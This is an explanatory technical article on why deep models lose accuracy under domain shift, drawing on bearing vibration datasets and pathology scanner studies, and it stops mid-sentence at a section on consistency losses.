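# Why deep models fail when moved from a simulation or one machine to the field, and how well the fixes work

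## Why test accuracy need not carry over to another machine

Domain shift is any difference in distribution between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why a deep network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights fitted to examples, does well in development and poorly afterwards. It arises when a hospital buys a different slide scanner, or when a robot controller trained in simulation is used on a real robot. Rotating machinery is well suited to studying domain shift because public collections of vibration recordings list the bearing, load and sensor for each signal.

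Most of this work concerns bearings. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) cites statistics in which damaged rolling bearings caused 40 to 70% of failures in motors and electric drives. Suppose an engineer fixes an accelerometer (a vibration sensor) to a laboratory test rig, runs healthy and damaged bearings in it, and trains a network to identify the damage from a fraction of a second of signal. The network is right 98% of the time on recordings kept back from training. The engineer then uses the network on a factory motor, which has another make of bearing in another housing. The sensor sits in a different spot, a pump runs nearby, and the load varies with production. The 98% is almost no guide to how accurate the network will be on this motor.

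Results from late 2026 support this. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) trains a single large network on data from many machines and tests it on machines not in that data. Accuracy stayed below 50% on every target dataset but one, where it reached 63.32%. The paper attributes the exception to this dataset resembling some of the training data in bearing type and running condition. In *FreqCondNorm* (2026), a network trained on four datasets and applied to a fifth scored 82.1% on one set of bearings, 24.7% on another, and 9.9% on gearbox recordings after training only on bearings. Transfer does sometimes work, but a good score on the source domain (the machine, device or condition that supplied the training data) does not show which target domains it will work on.

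### What a held-out score estimates

Call one short stretch of signal x and its label y, say "healthy" or "outer-ring damage". A joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pairing of signal and label turns up. What the engineer cares about is the true risk of a classifier f, its expected loss over that distribution:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

If the loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is simply the error rate. Nobody knows P, so training falls back on the average loss over N labelled examples, the empirical risk:

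R_emp(f) = (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the weights that make this average small. The resulting average makes the model look better than it is, because the weights have been fitted to those examples. Practitioners therefore hold back a test set and compute the same average on it once, at the end. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* that for the test average to be an unbiased estimate of R(f), the examples must be independent draws from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and the test set must play no part in training or in the choice of settings.

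When the assumption holds, a large test set gives a precise estimate of the risk under P, the distribution behind the test set. An error rate e measured on n test examples has a standard error of √(e(1−e)/n), so 2% error on 10,000 examples has a 95% margin of about 0.3 percentage points. But the factory motor has its own distribution and therefore its own risk, and the algebra implies no relation between the two risks.

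### Three public collections of bearing data

Much of the evidence on bearings comes from three collections, and their make-up limits what anyone can conclude from them.

The oldest and most used dataset is from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). CWRU's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes a 2-horsepower motor and bearings that each have one artificial pit, 7 to 40 thousandths of an inch across, made by electro-discharge machining (erosion by sparks). CWRU's *Bearing Data Center* gives the loads as 0 to 3 horsepower. Vieira and colleagues count 18 faulty bearings and only one pair of healthy ones in the part of the dataset they use.

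Lessmeier and colleagues recorded the Paderborn collection from 32 ball bearings of one standard size: 6 healthy, 12 with artificial damage and 14 with damage that developed in an accelerated lifetime test with excess load and thin oil. Each bearing ran under four combinations of speed, torque and radial load. The team made 20 four-second recordings per combination, at 64,000 samples a second.

Sehri, Dumond and Bouchard (2023) describe the Ottawa collection in *University of Ottawa constant load and speed rolling-element bearing vibration*. They ran 20 bearings without grease until damage grew, five for each of four fault locations (inner ring, outer ring, ball and cage). They recorded each bearing when it was healthy, when the fault was developing and when it was fully developed, always at 1,750 rpm. The load was 400 newtons, except for the ball faults, which developed under no load.

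A network could recognize the ball faults in the Ottawa dataset by the absence of load. The make of bearing also changed after the first five tests, and *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) lists fault type's correlation with both manufacturer and load as a limitation of the dataset. The same paper treats its CWRU test as a test of new operating conditions only, because it has no independent set of bearings.

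None of the three comes from a factory. Recordings of industrial faults are few, according to Lessmeier and colleagues, because most bearings last a long time and maintenance staff replace damaged ones before they fail. Even *Lab-to-Field Generalization Gap* (Iunusova and Archenti, 2025), which studies the step from laboratory to workshop, had to simulate workshop conditions by adding synthetic electrical hum, random noise and impulses to rig recordings of an unbalanced rotor. This tests resistance to noise, but not the effect of changing the machine, the mounting or the sensor.

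### Many windows, few bearings

The i.i.d. assumption fails in these data even before a model is moved to another machine, because networks take in short windows of signal and many windows come from the same recording. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik's 2026 benchmark, *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, cuts its Paderborn test recordings into windows of 8,192 samples that overlap by half. At that setting, a four-second recording would give 61 windows, a bearing would give 4,880, and the whole collection would give about 156,000 from only 32 bearings.

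Windows from one bearing share its exact damage, its fit in the housing and its small manufacturing quirks, so a classifier that gets one of them wrong will probably get many wrong. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With k windows per bearing, and a correlation ρ between the classifier's errors on two windows from the same bearing, n windows are worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

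independent examples. If ρ were 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the 156,000 Paderborn windows would be worth about 64. At an error rate of 5%, the standard error then grows from 0.06 percentage points to 2.7. This correction applies even to an honest test on bearings absent from training. If windows from one bearing land on both sides of the split, the score itself also rises, because the model can recognise the bearing instead of the fault.

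### How the distribution can change

The other failure is the move itself. Probability theory allows two ways of factoring the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of signals, p(y) is how common each bearing condition is, p(y | x) is how likely each condition is given a signal, and p(x | y) is the distribution of signals a given condition produces. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

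In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a network trained on a motor at 1,500 rpm might be used on the same motor, with the same bearings, at 900 rpm. It then receives signals that were rare or absent in training, although the relation between signals and labels is unchanged. A perfect classifier would lose no accuracy, but a network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) often does, because the empirical risk does not constrain its outputs where there were no training examples.

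In *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, 26 of the 32 bearings in the Paderborn dataset are damaged. In a well-kept factory, only one in a hundred might be, with each kind of damage producing the same vibration as in the dataset.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now means something different. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnostics* (Najah, 2026), a master's thesis on the Paderborn data, gives an example. In the recordings that Najah picked to represent each condition, an artificially damaged outer ring had a kurtosis (a measure of how spiky a signal is) of 11.58, and a naturally damaged one had 2.61. A naturally damaged inner ring had 2.20, below the healthy baseline. A model that had learned from artificial pits to treat a smooth signal as a sign of a healthy bearing would classify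 these naturally damaged bearings as healthy.

Lessmeier and colleagues found this difference between artificial and natural damage in 2016, using simpler classifiers. Their best vibration-based classifier reached 75.0% accuracy on natural damage when trained on artificial damage, against 98.3% when trained on natural damage instead. The classifier trained on artificial damage never confused healthy bearings with damaged ones, but it attributed 55 of 100 recordings of outer-ring damage to the inner ring. However, the 75.0% test included only one healthy bearing, and Vieira and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the 98.3%.

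Whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on the engineer's choice of input x. Two bearings in different health may have the same kurtosis but differ in how regularly the small shocks recur. Using the full waveform as input may then remove the contradiction, which is one reason preprocessing matters. Real moves also mix the three kinds of shift. Unlabeled recordings reveal only p(x), so a user can detect that the signals have changed but cannot tell whether a given signal still indicates the same condition.

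### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Label shift also distorts the scores people use to measure how much performance drops. A detector might flag 95% of faulty bearings and pass 90% of healthy ones on every machine. With Paderborn's mix of bearings, its accuracy would be 94%, and 98% of its alarms would be genuine. If one bearing in a hundred were faulty, its accuracy would still be 90%, but only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine.

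Macro-F1 brings this out better. For each class c, count the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), compute

F1_c = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and average over the classes, so that a rare fault weighs as much as the healthy state. A perfect classifier scores 1. The imaginary detector falls from 0.91 to 0.55. Knap and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to accuracy because classes in bearing data are so often unbalanced, but the example shows that it, too, moves with the share of faults, even when the detector has not changed at all.

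The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this because it does not depend on the share of faults, which is why Vieira and colleagues use it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example gets a higher fault score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it can miss a failure when a model moves to another machine. If every score on the new machine rises by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, but the old alarm threshold may now flag every bearing.

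Knap and colleagues trained standard networks without adaptation and tested them across six kinds of change. When the motor load changed on CWRU, macro-F1 was 1.000. It was 0.637 from artificial to natural damage on Paderborn, 0.537 from 1,500 to 900 rpm, and 0.512 from smaller to larger pits on CWRU. With a different sampling rate and measurement setup it was 0.363, where guessing among three classes would give about a third. On new Paderborn bearings it was 0.326, where guessing among four classes would give about a quarter.

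These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the tests by difficulty. The easy load test changed the speed by about 1% between the nearest loads, from 1,750 to 1,730 rpm, and used the same faulty bearings for training and testing. In the sampling-rate test, the networks received 2,048 raw samples at both rates, which covers 171 milliseconds of signal at the source rate but 43 at the target rate. Resampling might well recover part of the lost accuracy. The test on new bearings held out four bearings, one per class. One of them, with scattered dents on its outer ring, is among those that Najah's classifier almost never got right when they were left out of training. Knap and colleagues report a spread of only 0.008 across three training runs, but that reflects the random starting weights, and a different choice of four bearings could change the result much more.

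### What the user has from the target machine

The available fixes depend more on what data the target machine can supply than on the kind of shift, which the user seldom knows.

| Data from the target machine | What they reveal | What stays unknown | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before installation | The error rate, and whether the signals differ at all | Domain generalisation: train on several source machines and hope to cover the new one |
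| Healthy recordings only | The normal range of the signal; the false-alarm rate | What faults look like here, and how many the model misses | Anomaly detection: raise an alarm on departures from normal |
| Recordings without labels | Which signals occur | Whether they still mean the same; the error rate | Unsupervised domain adaptation: train on labelled source and unlabelled target data together |
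| A few labelled recordings, faults included | A rough error rate; some evidence of what signals mean here | Faults and conditions missing from the sample | Fine-tuning: train the existing model further on the new labels |

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of about 200 studies, describes domain adaptation as training on the source and then fine-tuning on some target data, which merges the last two rows. "Domain" often means only a speed and load setting on a single rig, so a paper on "cross-domain diagnosis" may cover only one machine.

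The rows also overlap more in a factory than their definitions suggest. A motor that has run well for a year supplies plenty of unlabeled recordings, but nearly all of them are healthy, so a method that assumes the target data has the same mix of faults as the source will be wrong. Only in the last row can the user measure missed faults before relying on the model. In the other three, model selection (choosing the settings and the final network) has to rely on source data or indirect signs, and the network that scores best on source data may not be the best one for the factory.

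## How speed, load, noise and sensors change the signal

In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner ring, which usually turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which usually stays still in the housing. When a ball rolls over a pit in either ring, it gives the metal a short shock. The shocks excite the natural frequencies of the bearing and its housing, as an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine explains, so the metal rings briefly after each one. An accelerometer turns the ringing into a voltage, which a converter stores as a list of numbers. These numbers are the network's only input, and a difference between two machines at any step can change them, even if both bearings have the same pit.

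### The recording as a chain of steps

A simple model of the stored signal is

x[n] = (s ∗ h)(n/f_s) + w(n/f_s)

The source s(t) is the train of shocks. The transfer path h(t) is the sensor's output after a single shock of unit strength, so it includes the effects of the housing, mounting and sensor. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each shock with a copy of h scaled by the shock's strength, then adds up the copies. The term w(t) is noise from everything else. The converter takes f_s samples a second, so sample n falls at time n/f_s.

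Before sampling, the model has a simpler form in terms of frequency, because convolution becomes multiplication:

X(f) = S(f) H(f) + W(f)

Speed, load and damage mainly affect S. A different housing or sensor changes H, and different surroundings change W. Regular shocks produce narrow peaks in S at multiples of the shock rate, and H makes some of these peaks larger and others smaller. When the shaft speeds up, the peaks move farther apart, but the housing's resonances stay at the same frequencies.

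The model is a simplification, because in a real bearing the path from a pit in the inner ring to the sensor changes as the ring turns, and load can stiffen the bearing, which shifts its resonances. The model still separates the main causes well enough to quantify some of them.

### How often the shocks come

Suppose the shaft turns f_r times a second. The bearing has Z balls of diameter d, and their centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the pitch circle. The contact angle α is the angle at which the balls press on the rings, and is zero in the bearings discussed here. The inner raceway then moves at a speed of π f_r (D − d cos α) where the balls touch it, while the outer raceway stands still. A ball that rolls between them without slipping travels at half that speed, so it circles the bearing (f_r/2)(1 − (d/D) cos α) times a second. All Z balls pass over a pit in the outer ring on each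 circuit, so the pit produces shocks at the outer-race fault frequency

f_o = (Z/2) f_r (1 − (d/D) cos α)

In practice balls slip a little, and the measured frequency can differ slightly from the formula.

The drive-end bearing in the CWRU motor has nine 7.94 mm balls on a 39.04 mm pitch circle, so f_o = 3.585 f_r. Lessmeier and colleagues list eight 6.75 mm balls on a 28.55 mm pitch circle for the Paderborn bearings, so f_o = 3.054 f_r. The CWRU speeds below come from Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data*.

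| Dataset and setting | Shaft speed | f_r | f_o | Change in f_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, no load | 1,797 rpm | 29.95 Hz | 107.4 Hz | |
| CWRU, 3 horsepower | 1,730 rpm | 28.83 Hz | 103.4 Hz | −3.7% |
| Paderborn, fast | 1,500 rpm | 25 Hz | 76.4 Hz | |
| Paderborn, slow | 900 rpm | 15 Hz | 45.8 Hz | −40% |

f_o moves by 4 Hz on CWRU and by 30.5 Hz on Paderborn, but papers describe both changes as a move to a new operating condition. A window of 2,048 samples at 12 kHz divides the spectrum into bins 5.9 Hz wide, so on CWRU the lowest fault peak moves by less than one bin, although its higher multiples move further. A good score on the CWRU change is very weak evidence that a model can handle the Paderborn change.

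Fault frequencies also depend on the bearing's geometry. At 1,500 rpm, a pit in the outer ring would produce 89.6 shocks a second in the CWRU type of bearing, 17% more than in the Paderborn type. Switching to another make of the same size changes the frequencies much less. Lessmeier and colleagues used bearings from three manufacturers and put the variation at no more than 1 to 2%.

For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, which gives 123.6 Hz at 1,500 rpm and 74.2 Hz at 900 rpm for the Paderborn bearing. The 900 rpm value is within 3% of the outer-ring frequency at 1,500 rpm, so a peak near 75 Hz indicates outer-ring damage at 1,500 rpm but inner-ring damage at 900 rpm. A change in speed alone can therefore cause a concept shift for a network that doesn't take shaft speed as an input.

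### Speed and load

The CWRU data cannot separate the effects of speed and load, because the motor slows down as its load rises. The Paderborn team changed speed, torque and radial force one at a time, and Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026) used those recordings in *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?* They took three healthy bearings, three with outer-ring damage and three with inner-ring damage, and kept each bearing entirely in training or testing. From each window they computed the envelope, the outline of the ringing, whose spectrum has peaks at the fault frequencies. They then trained a Fourier neural operator on recordings made at 1,500 rpm. This type of network does much of its computation on the frequency components of its input.

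The network's average accuracy over nine runs was 0.95 when the torque fell from 0.7 to 0.1 newton-metres, and 0.93 when the radial force fell from 1,000 to 400 newtons. When the speed fell to 900 rpm, accuracy was 0.36, about the same as guessing. The same kind of network reached 0.97 after training on labelled recordings made at 900 rpm, so the slower recordings contained the necessary information.

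At 900 rpm the network recognised all the healthy windows but only 3% of those with outer-ring damage and 4% of those with inner-ring damage. These errors fit the formula, and Nagaswetha and Pathak explain that the fault peaks had moved to frequencies the network had learned to ignore. The network mainly missed the damage, which is worse for a maintenance team than confusing the two rings, the error that the near-coincidence at 75 Hz might suggest.

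A convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides short learned filters along the signal, scored 0.38 on the change of speed, 0.81 on torque and 0.78 on radial force. But it reached only 0.65 even when trained at the slower speed, so the change of speed doesn't explain all of its weakness.

Load looks especially harmless in this study because Nagaswetha and Pathak scaled every window to the same variance, which removes differences in overall signal strength before the network receives the data. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* that load mostly changes the signal's strength, whereas speed also changes its frequencies. They compared the two on a gearbox, without giving the network the speed or load. When the torque varied between 20 and 15 newton-metres, the network was right every time. When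 the speed varied by the same 25%, between 2,000 and 1,500 rpm, its average accuracy on a broken tooth was 0.80. The training data included both steady speeds, so this test was milder than a move to a speed not in the training data.

Speed also affects the strength of the vibration. In *Correcting Domain Shifts in Electric Motor Vibration Data for Unseen Operating Conditions*, Wheat, Habibi and colleagues (2025) expect vibration energy to change almost linearly with speed away from the machine's resonances. Near a resonance, a small change in speed can have a large effect. They note that healthy and damaged bearings follow different curves. A network that has learned to treat strong vibration as a sign of damage could therefore raise an alarm over a healthy bearing that is turning faster.

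Both the direction and the size of the load affect the vibration. Balls press hardest on the part of the outer ring that carries the load, called the load zone. Case Western Reserve University recorded outer-ring pits at three, six and twelve o'clock because a pit's position relative to this zone affects the vibration. If a worker refits a belt so that it pulls from another side, the same pit may produce stronger or weaker shocks at the same rate.

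### The shape of the damage

The comb of peaks is expected only when the pit is small. Lessmeier and colleagues set the limit at the diameter of a ball, which is 6.75 mm in their bearings. If the damage is shorter than that, only one ball touches it at a time, and the shocks stay separate. Longer damage tends to produce broadband vibration, which is often hard to tell from noise. The CWRU pits are all about 1 mm or less, far below this limit.

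Artificial damage also has sharper edges than natural damage. Lessmeier and colleagues note that spark erosion and drilling leave an abrupt step between the damaged and undamaged surface. They made some of their artificial pits with a hand-held electric engraver to get the irregular surface and shallow depth of real pitting. In the model, two pits in the same place can have the same f_o but produce shocks of different shape and strength.

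A pit in the inner ring passes through the load zone once per turn of the shaft, so its shocks grow and fade at the shaft frequency. This adds smaller peaks, called sidebands, on either side of the main fault peak, spaced 25 Hz apart at 1,500 rpm. Lessmeier and colleagues found this pattern in their recordings and note that it makes inner-ring damage harder to detect.

### Housing, mounting and sensor

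The shocks reach the sensor through metal whose resonances depend on its mass, stiffness and joints. Nagaswetha and Pathak used the band from 2 to 6 kHz for Paderborn and from 2.5 to 4.5 kHz for CWRU to capture this ringing. A network trained on raw waveforms can easily learn one housing's resonant frequencies as part of the fault's signature, but these frequencies will differ in another housing.

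The sensor's mounting is also part of the path the vibration travels. The CWRU accelerometers sat on magnetic bases at the top of the motor housing, and the Paderborn sensor sat on an adapter above the test bearing. A magnetic base acts as a slightly springy link with its own resonance, and it passes on little vibration at frequencies well above that resonance.

Results from Wheat and colleagues suggest that sensor position can affect accuracy. They put one accelerometer on the casing of a motor and another underneath the test bench, then used a simple classifier to tell healthy bearings from damaged ones at new speeds. With ordinary spectra as input, accuracy was 59% for the sensor on the motor and 31% for the one under the bench. Guessing would give 50%. The study had only six bearings, so neither figure is precise. The classifier was trained and tested on the same sensor position, so the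 results compare how useful the two positions are but do not show what happens when someone moves a sensor after training. Studies that record one object with several devices answer that question more directly.

Electronics also limit the frequencies a recording can contain. The Paderborn amplifier filtered out frequencies above 30 kHz. A recording sampled at 12 kHz cannot represent anything above 6 kHz, half its sampling rate. If a network trained on the Paderborn data relies on ringing at 10 kHz, no processing can recover that ringing from such a recording.

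### Noise, temperature and wear

Noise does most harm where the fault peaks are weak. *Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation* makes a further point about classes:

 noise of equal strength may hide some kinds of fault more than others, and transfer may then fail for those kinds in particular. *Global-focal Adaptation with Information Separation for Noise-robust Transfer Fault Diagnosis* (2025) proposes its method partly for this reason, and observes that most earlier transfer methods assumed clean data. Inner-ring damage is a likely victim, because its energy is spread over many sidebands and each of them is easier to drown out.

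Temperature changes the thickness of the oil film and the clearances inside the bearing. Lessmeier and colleagues kept the temperature in the Paderborn tests at roughly 45 to 50 °C. This makes the other comparisons cleaner, but the data cannot be used to test how a cold start affects a classifier.

Even healthy bearings differ in wear. Of the six healthy Paderborn bearings, K001 had run for more than 50 hours before the recordings, and the other five had run for 1 to 19 hours. This difference matters for the benchmark below because two of its tests use K001 as the only healthy test bearing.

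### Six shifts under one protocol

Knap and colleagues tested four classical and four deep models on their six kinds of change. They split the recordings between training and testing before cutting them into windows, so no recording was used for both. The classical models (logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and k-nearest neighbours) used summary measures of each window, such as its amplitude, its spikiness, and the centre and spread of its spectrum. The deep models worked on the window itself. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without sliding filters, and the other three were CNNs that took in the waveform, its spectrum, or a spectrogram (a series of spectra from successive short stretches).

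The team ran each classical model once. After running each deep model once, it picked one for each shift and retrained it with three random seeds, which set the starting weights. The table gives macro-F1 and, for the retrained models, the standard deviation over the three seeds.

| What changes | Training data | Test data | Classes | Best classical model | Selected deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
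| Load (CWRU) | 1,797, 1,772 and 1,750 rpm | 1,730 rpm | 4 | XGBoost, 0.994 | Waveform CNN, 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Sampling rate (CWRU) | Faults at 12 kHz | Faults at 48 kHz | 3 | XGBoost, 0.233 | Spectrogram CNN, 0.363 ± 0.013 |
| Pit size (CWRU) | 0.007 and 0.014 inch | 0.021 inch | 3 | Logistic regression, 0.401 | MLP, 0.512 ± 0.008 |
| Speed (Paderborn) | Three settings at 1,500 rpm | 900 rpm | 4 | XGBoost, 0.491 | Waveform CNN, 0.537 ± 0.022 |
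| Origin of damage (Paderborn) | Artificial | Natural | 3 | Logistic regression, 0.634 | Spectrogram CNN, 0.637 ± 0.050 |
| Bearing (Paderborn) | All other bearings | Four held-out bearings | 4 | Logistic regression, 0.355 | Waveform CNN, 0.326 ± 0.008 |

Deep models score higher in five rows, but often only slightly. For the change from artificial to natural damage, their lead is 0.003, far less than the variation between seeds. On new bearings, logistic regression did better than the CNN, which took about two hours to train.

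None of the four deep models was best on every change. In the first round, the MLP was the worst of them when the load changed, at 0.781, and the best when the pit size changed, at 0.515. When the origin of damage changed, the four scored between 0.263 and 0.649. Each row of the table shows the deep model with the highest test score in the first round. Someone with no labels from the target machine could not choose a model this way and should expect a lower score.

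The speed test is also easier than real use because the same bearings supply the training and test recordings, yet macro-F1 reached only 0.537. Nagaswetha and Pathak reported a score of 0.36 for the same drop in speed on bearings absent from training. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different classes, inputs and measures.

### When the sampling rate changes

The score of 0.363 appears to show that a new measurement setup is one of the hardest changes of all, and Knap and colleagues read it that way. But the models received 2,048 samples at either rate, without resampling. The frequency at bin k of a spectrum from N samples is

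f = k f_s / N

When the signal is sampled at 12 kHz, each bin is 5.86 Hz wide and a 3 kHz resonance falls in bin 512. At 48 kHz, each bin is 23.4 Hz wide and the same resonance falls in bin 128, which represented 750 Hz in the training data. Bin 512 now represents 12 kHz, a frequency the training recordings could not contain.

The waveform changes just as much. One cycle of the 3 kHz ringing takes 4 samples at the lower sampling rate and 16 at the higher one. At 1,797 rpm, the gap between shocks from an outer-ring pit grows from 112 samples to 447, so a window holds fewer than 5 shocks instead of about 18. Measured in samples, the motor's speed and the housing's resonant frequencies both appear to drop to a quarter of their original values, although the machine itself has not changed.

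The first-round scores fit this explanation. The CNN that took the spectrum as input, where the shift from bin 512 to bin 128 appears most directly, scored 0.175, the lowest of the eight models. The four classical models scored between 0.226 and 0.233. A classifier that gave every window the same label would score about 0.23 if that label were right for a little over half of them, so these models may have been assigning nearly every window to one class.

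The 0.363 therefore shows what can happen when an engineer replaces a data logger and forgets to convert the sampling rate, but not whether the new setup itself makes faults hard to recognise. Measuring that would require filtering out frequencies above 6 kHz, which a 12 kHz sampling rate cannot capture, then reducing the 48 kHz recordings to 12 kHz and repeating the test.

A difference in sampling rate may also have contributed to the perfect score on the change of load. Nagaswetha and Pathak report that CWRU's healthy recordings have a sampling rate of 48 kHz, while the fault recordings they used have 12 kHz, and they converted the healthy ones before training. Knap and colleagues list both as 12 kHz and did no resampling. If they used the healthy recordings at 48 kHz, the network could have distinguished healthy bearings from damaged ones by sampling rate alone, in both training and testing.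 This would not explain how it distinguished the three kinds of fault, but the reuse of the same damaged bearings may.

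## The same object recorded by different devices

Moving a model from a test rig to a factory changes the bearing, the housing and the sensor together, so nobody can tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from the sensor. Paired recordings, in which several devices record the same object, can isolate the sensor's effect because any consistent difference between the recordings comes from the devices. In the model of the signal chain, S stays fixed while H and W change.

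Recording the same object with different devices is much easier with tissue than with bearings. A pathology laboratory cuts a thin slice of a tumour, stains it with a purple and a pink dye, and mounts it on a glass slide. The same slide can then go through many scanners, which differ in optics, lighting, colour processing and file compression. Each image is too large for a network, so software cuts it into small tiles. A large pretrained model, known as a pathology foundation model, turns each tile into a list of numbers, called its features. A small classifier then combines the features of all the tiles into one prediction for the slide.

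Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut ten matching regions from each slide, which gave 480 regions and 2,400 images. They first plotted the features of all the images without using the pairing. The scanners overlapped so much that they seemed to make little difference. The team then subtracted, for each region, the features of the image from one reference scanner, and the scanners separated clearly. A simple model explains why. Suppose the features of region i on scanner s are

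z = tᵢ + bₛ

where tᵢ depends on the tissue and bₛ on the scanner. Tissue varies so much between regions that it hides bₛ, but subtracting two scans of one region cancels tᵢ.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a network to outline cancer and the surrounding tissue, and compared its outlines for two scans of the same region. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is the F1 formula applied to pixels, treating the outline from one scan as the true labels. The score averaged 84.9 out of 100 over the ten pairs of scanners and was 75.6 for the worst pair. The training slides came from only two of the five scanners.

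### Recognising the scanner, changing the prediction, losing accuracy

A scanner can affect the features, change the prediction for a slide, or lower accuracy. Researchers often take one of these effects as evidence of another, but the simple model shows how one can occur without the other.

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score w·z + c and reports cancer if the score is above zero. Switching from scanner 1 to scanner 2 adds

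δ = w·(b₂ − b₁)

to every score. If the scanner difference is at right angles to w, δ is zero and no prediction changes, even though another classifier could identify the scanner perfectly from the same features. If δ is not zero, slides with scores close to the threshold change class, but the AUROC stays the same, as it does whenever all scores shift equally.

Predictions can change between scanners without accuracy falling. Suppose a two-class classifier gives different answers on two scanners for 20% of slides. For each of these slides, one answer is right and the other is wrong. The two accuracies could differ by as much as 20 percentage points, or they could be identical if the classifier is wrong on half of these slides with each scanner. Their average cannot exceed 90%.

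The same separation appears in real classifiers, which are not linear. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, took features from eight pretrained models and trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner. It was correct 98.6 to 100% of the time on patients from another clinical trial. They also trained classifiers to predict survival after bowel cancer and checked how often two images from one patient received the same prediction. Agreement was about 80% with a model called Hibou-L, 86% with Phikon-v2, and 90 to 93% with the other six. Hibou-L's features were the hardest to trace to a scanner, yet its predictions were the least stable. The scanner does not account for all of the disagreement, because the comparison included a second slice of each tumour that a British laboratory had stained and scanned.

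In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, on five devices and compared 14 pretrained networks. Two of the devices were the same scanner model, and almost every network produced nearly the same features from both, so rescanning alone cannot explain the larger differences between other devices.

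The team trained classifiers on a separate American collection to predict tumour grade and three routine markers. AUROC was mostly similar across the scanners, although for grade it was lower on one 20× device with most networks. The predicted classes varied much more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if every slide gets the same class on all five scanners and 0 if agreement is no better than chance, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the network and the task. The predicted probabilities also shifted systematically with the scanner, so a fixed threshold would miss more cancers of a given type on one device than on another.

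High consistency across scanners can also be misleading. A network trained on everyday photographs gave the smallest distances between scans of the same slide, but only because it placed all the slides close together. It was among the worst at finding the matching slide on another scanner. Only 8.8% of the patients were positive for HER2, one of the three markers, and a classifier that labelled every patient negative would give the same results on every scanner while missing all the positive patients.

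*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) measured how much a badly placed threshold lowers F1. The team trained a small network to recognise dividing cells by reproducing the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Each of the three scanners recorded a different set of 50 patients, so the data are not paired. On a scanner absent from training, distillation raised the small network's AUROC from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, but changed its F1 by no more than 0.013 in either direction. The team then added a single constant to all the scores, chosen to make the small network agree with the large one on unlabelled images from the new scanner. With the best of the large networks, this raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, as high as with a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels. The large network scored 0.814,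 so the threshold explains only part of the gap between the two networks.

### Whether larger pretrained models suffer less

The strongest evidence that scale helps comes from PathoROB, a benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. It covers 20 pretrained models and 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at the nearest neighbours of each tile in feature space:

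RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. An index value near 1 means that the features reflect tissue type more than hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that the index correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the work, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a malignant tile normal because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

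PathoROB compares hospitals, however, so the patients, cutting and staining change along with the scanner. When Thiringer and colleagues changed only the scanner, larger and newer models were not reliably better. H0-mini, a small network distilled from H-Optimus-0, was often more consistent than the original. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, was among the least consistent across scanners, although it ranks third in PathoROB's published results. Both results can be right, because a model may keep tissue classes apart across hospitals and still represent each slide noticeably differently when the scanner changes.

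Other tests also give little evidence that scale alone helps. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) found that pathology models trained on over 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer. Asif and Minhas (2026) found that pathology models withstood artificial image changes better than older convolutional networks, with diminishing returns from size. The kind of training data may matter more. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which learned from images with captions, were the most consistent models in Thiringer and colleagues' study. For one difficult pair of scanners, CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides to their rescans, against 25.8% for Phikon-v2. However, neither CONCH model was among the most accurate at the medical tasks.

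### Training on matched recordings

Matched recordings can also supply a training signal. The simplest version adds a consistency loss to the ordinary one:

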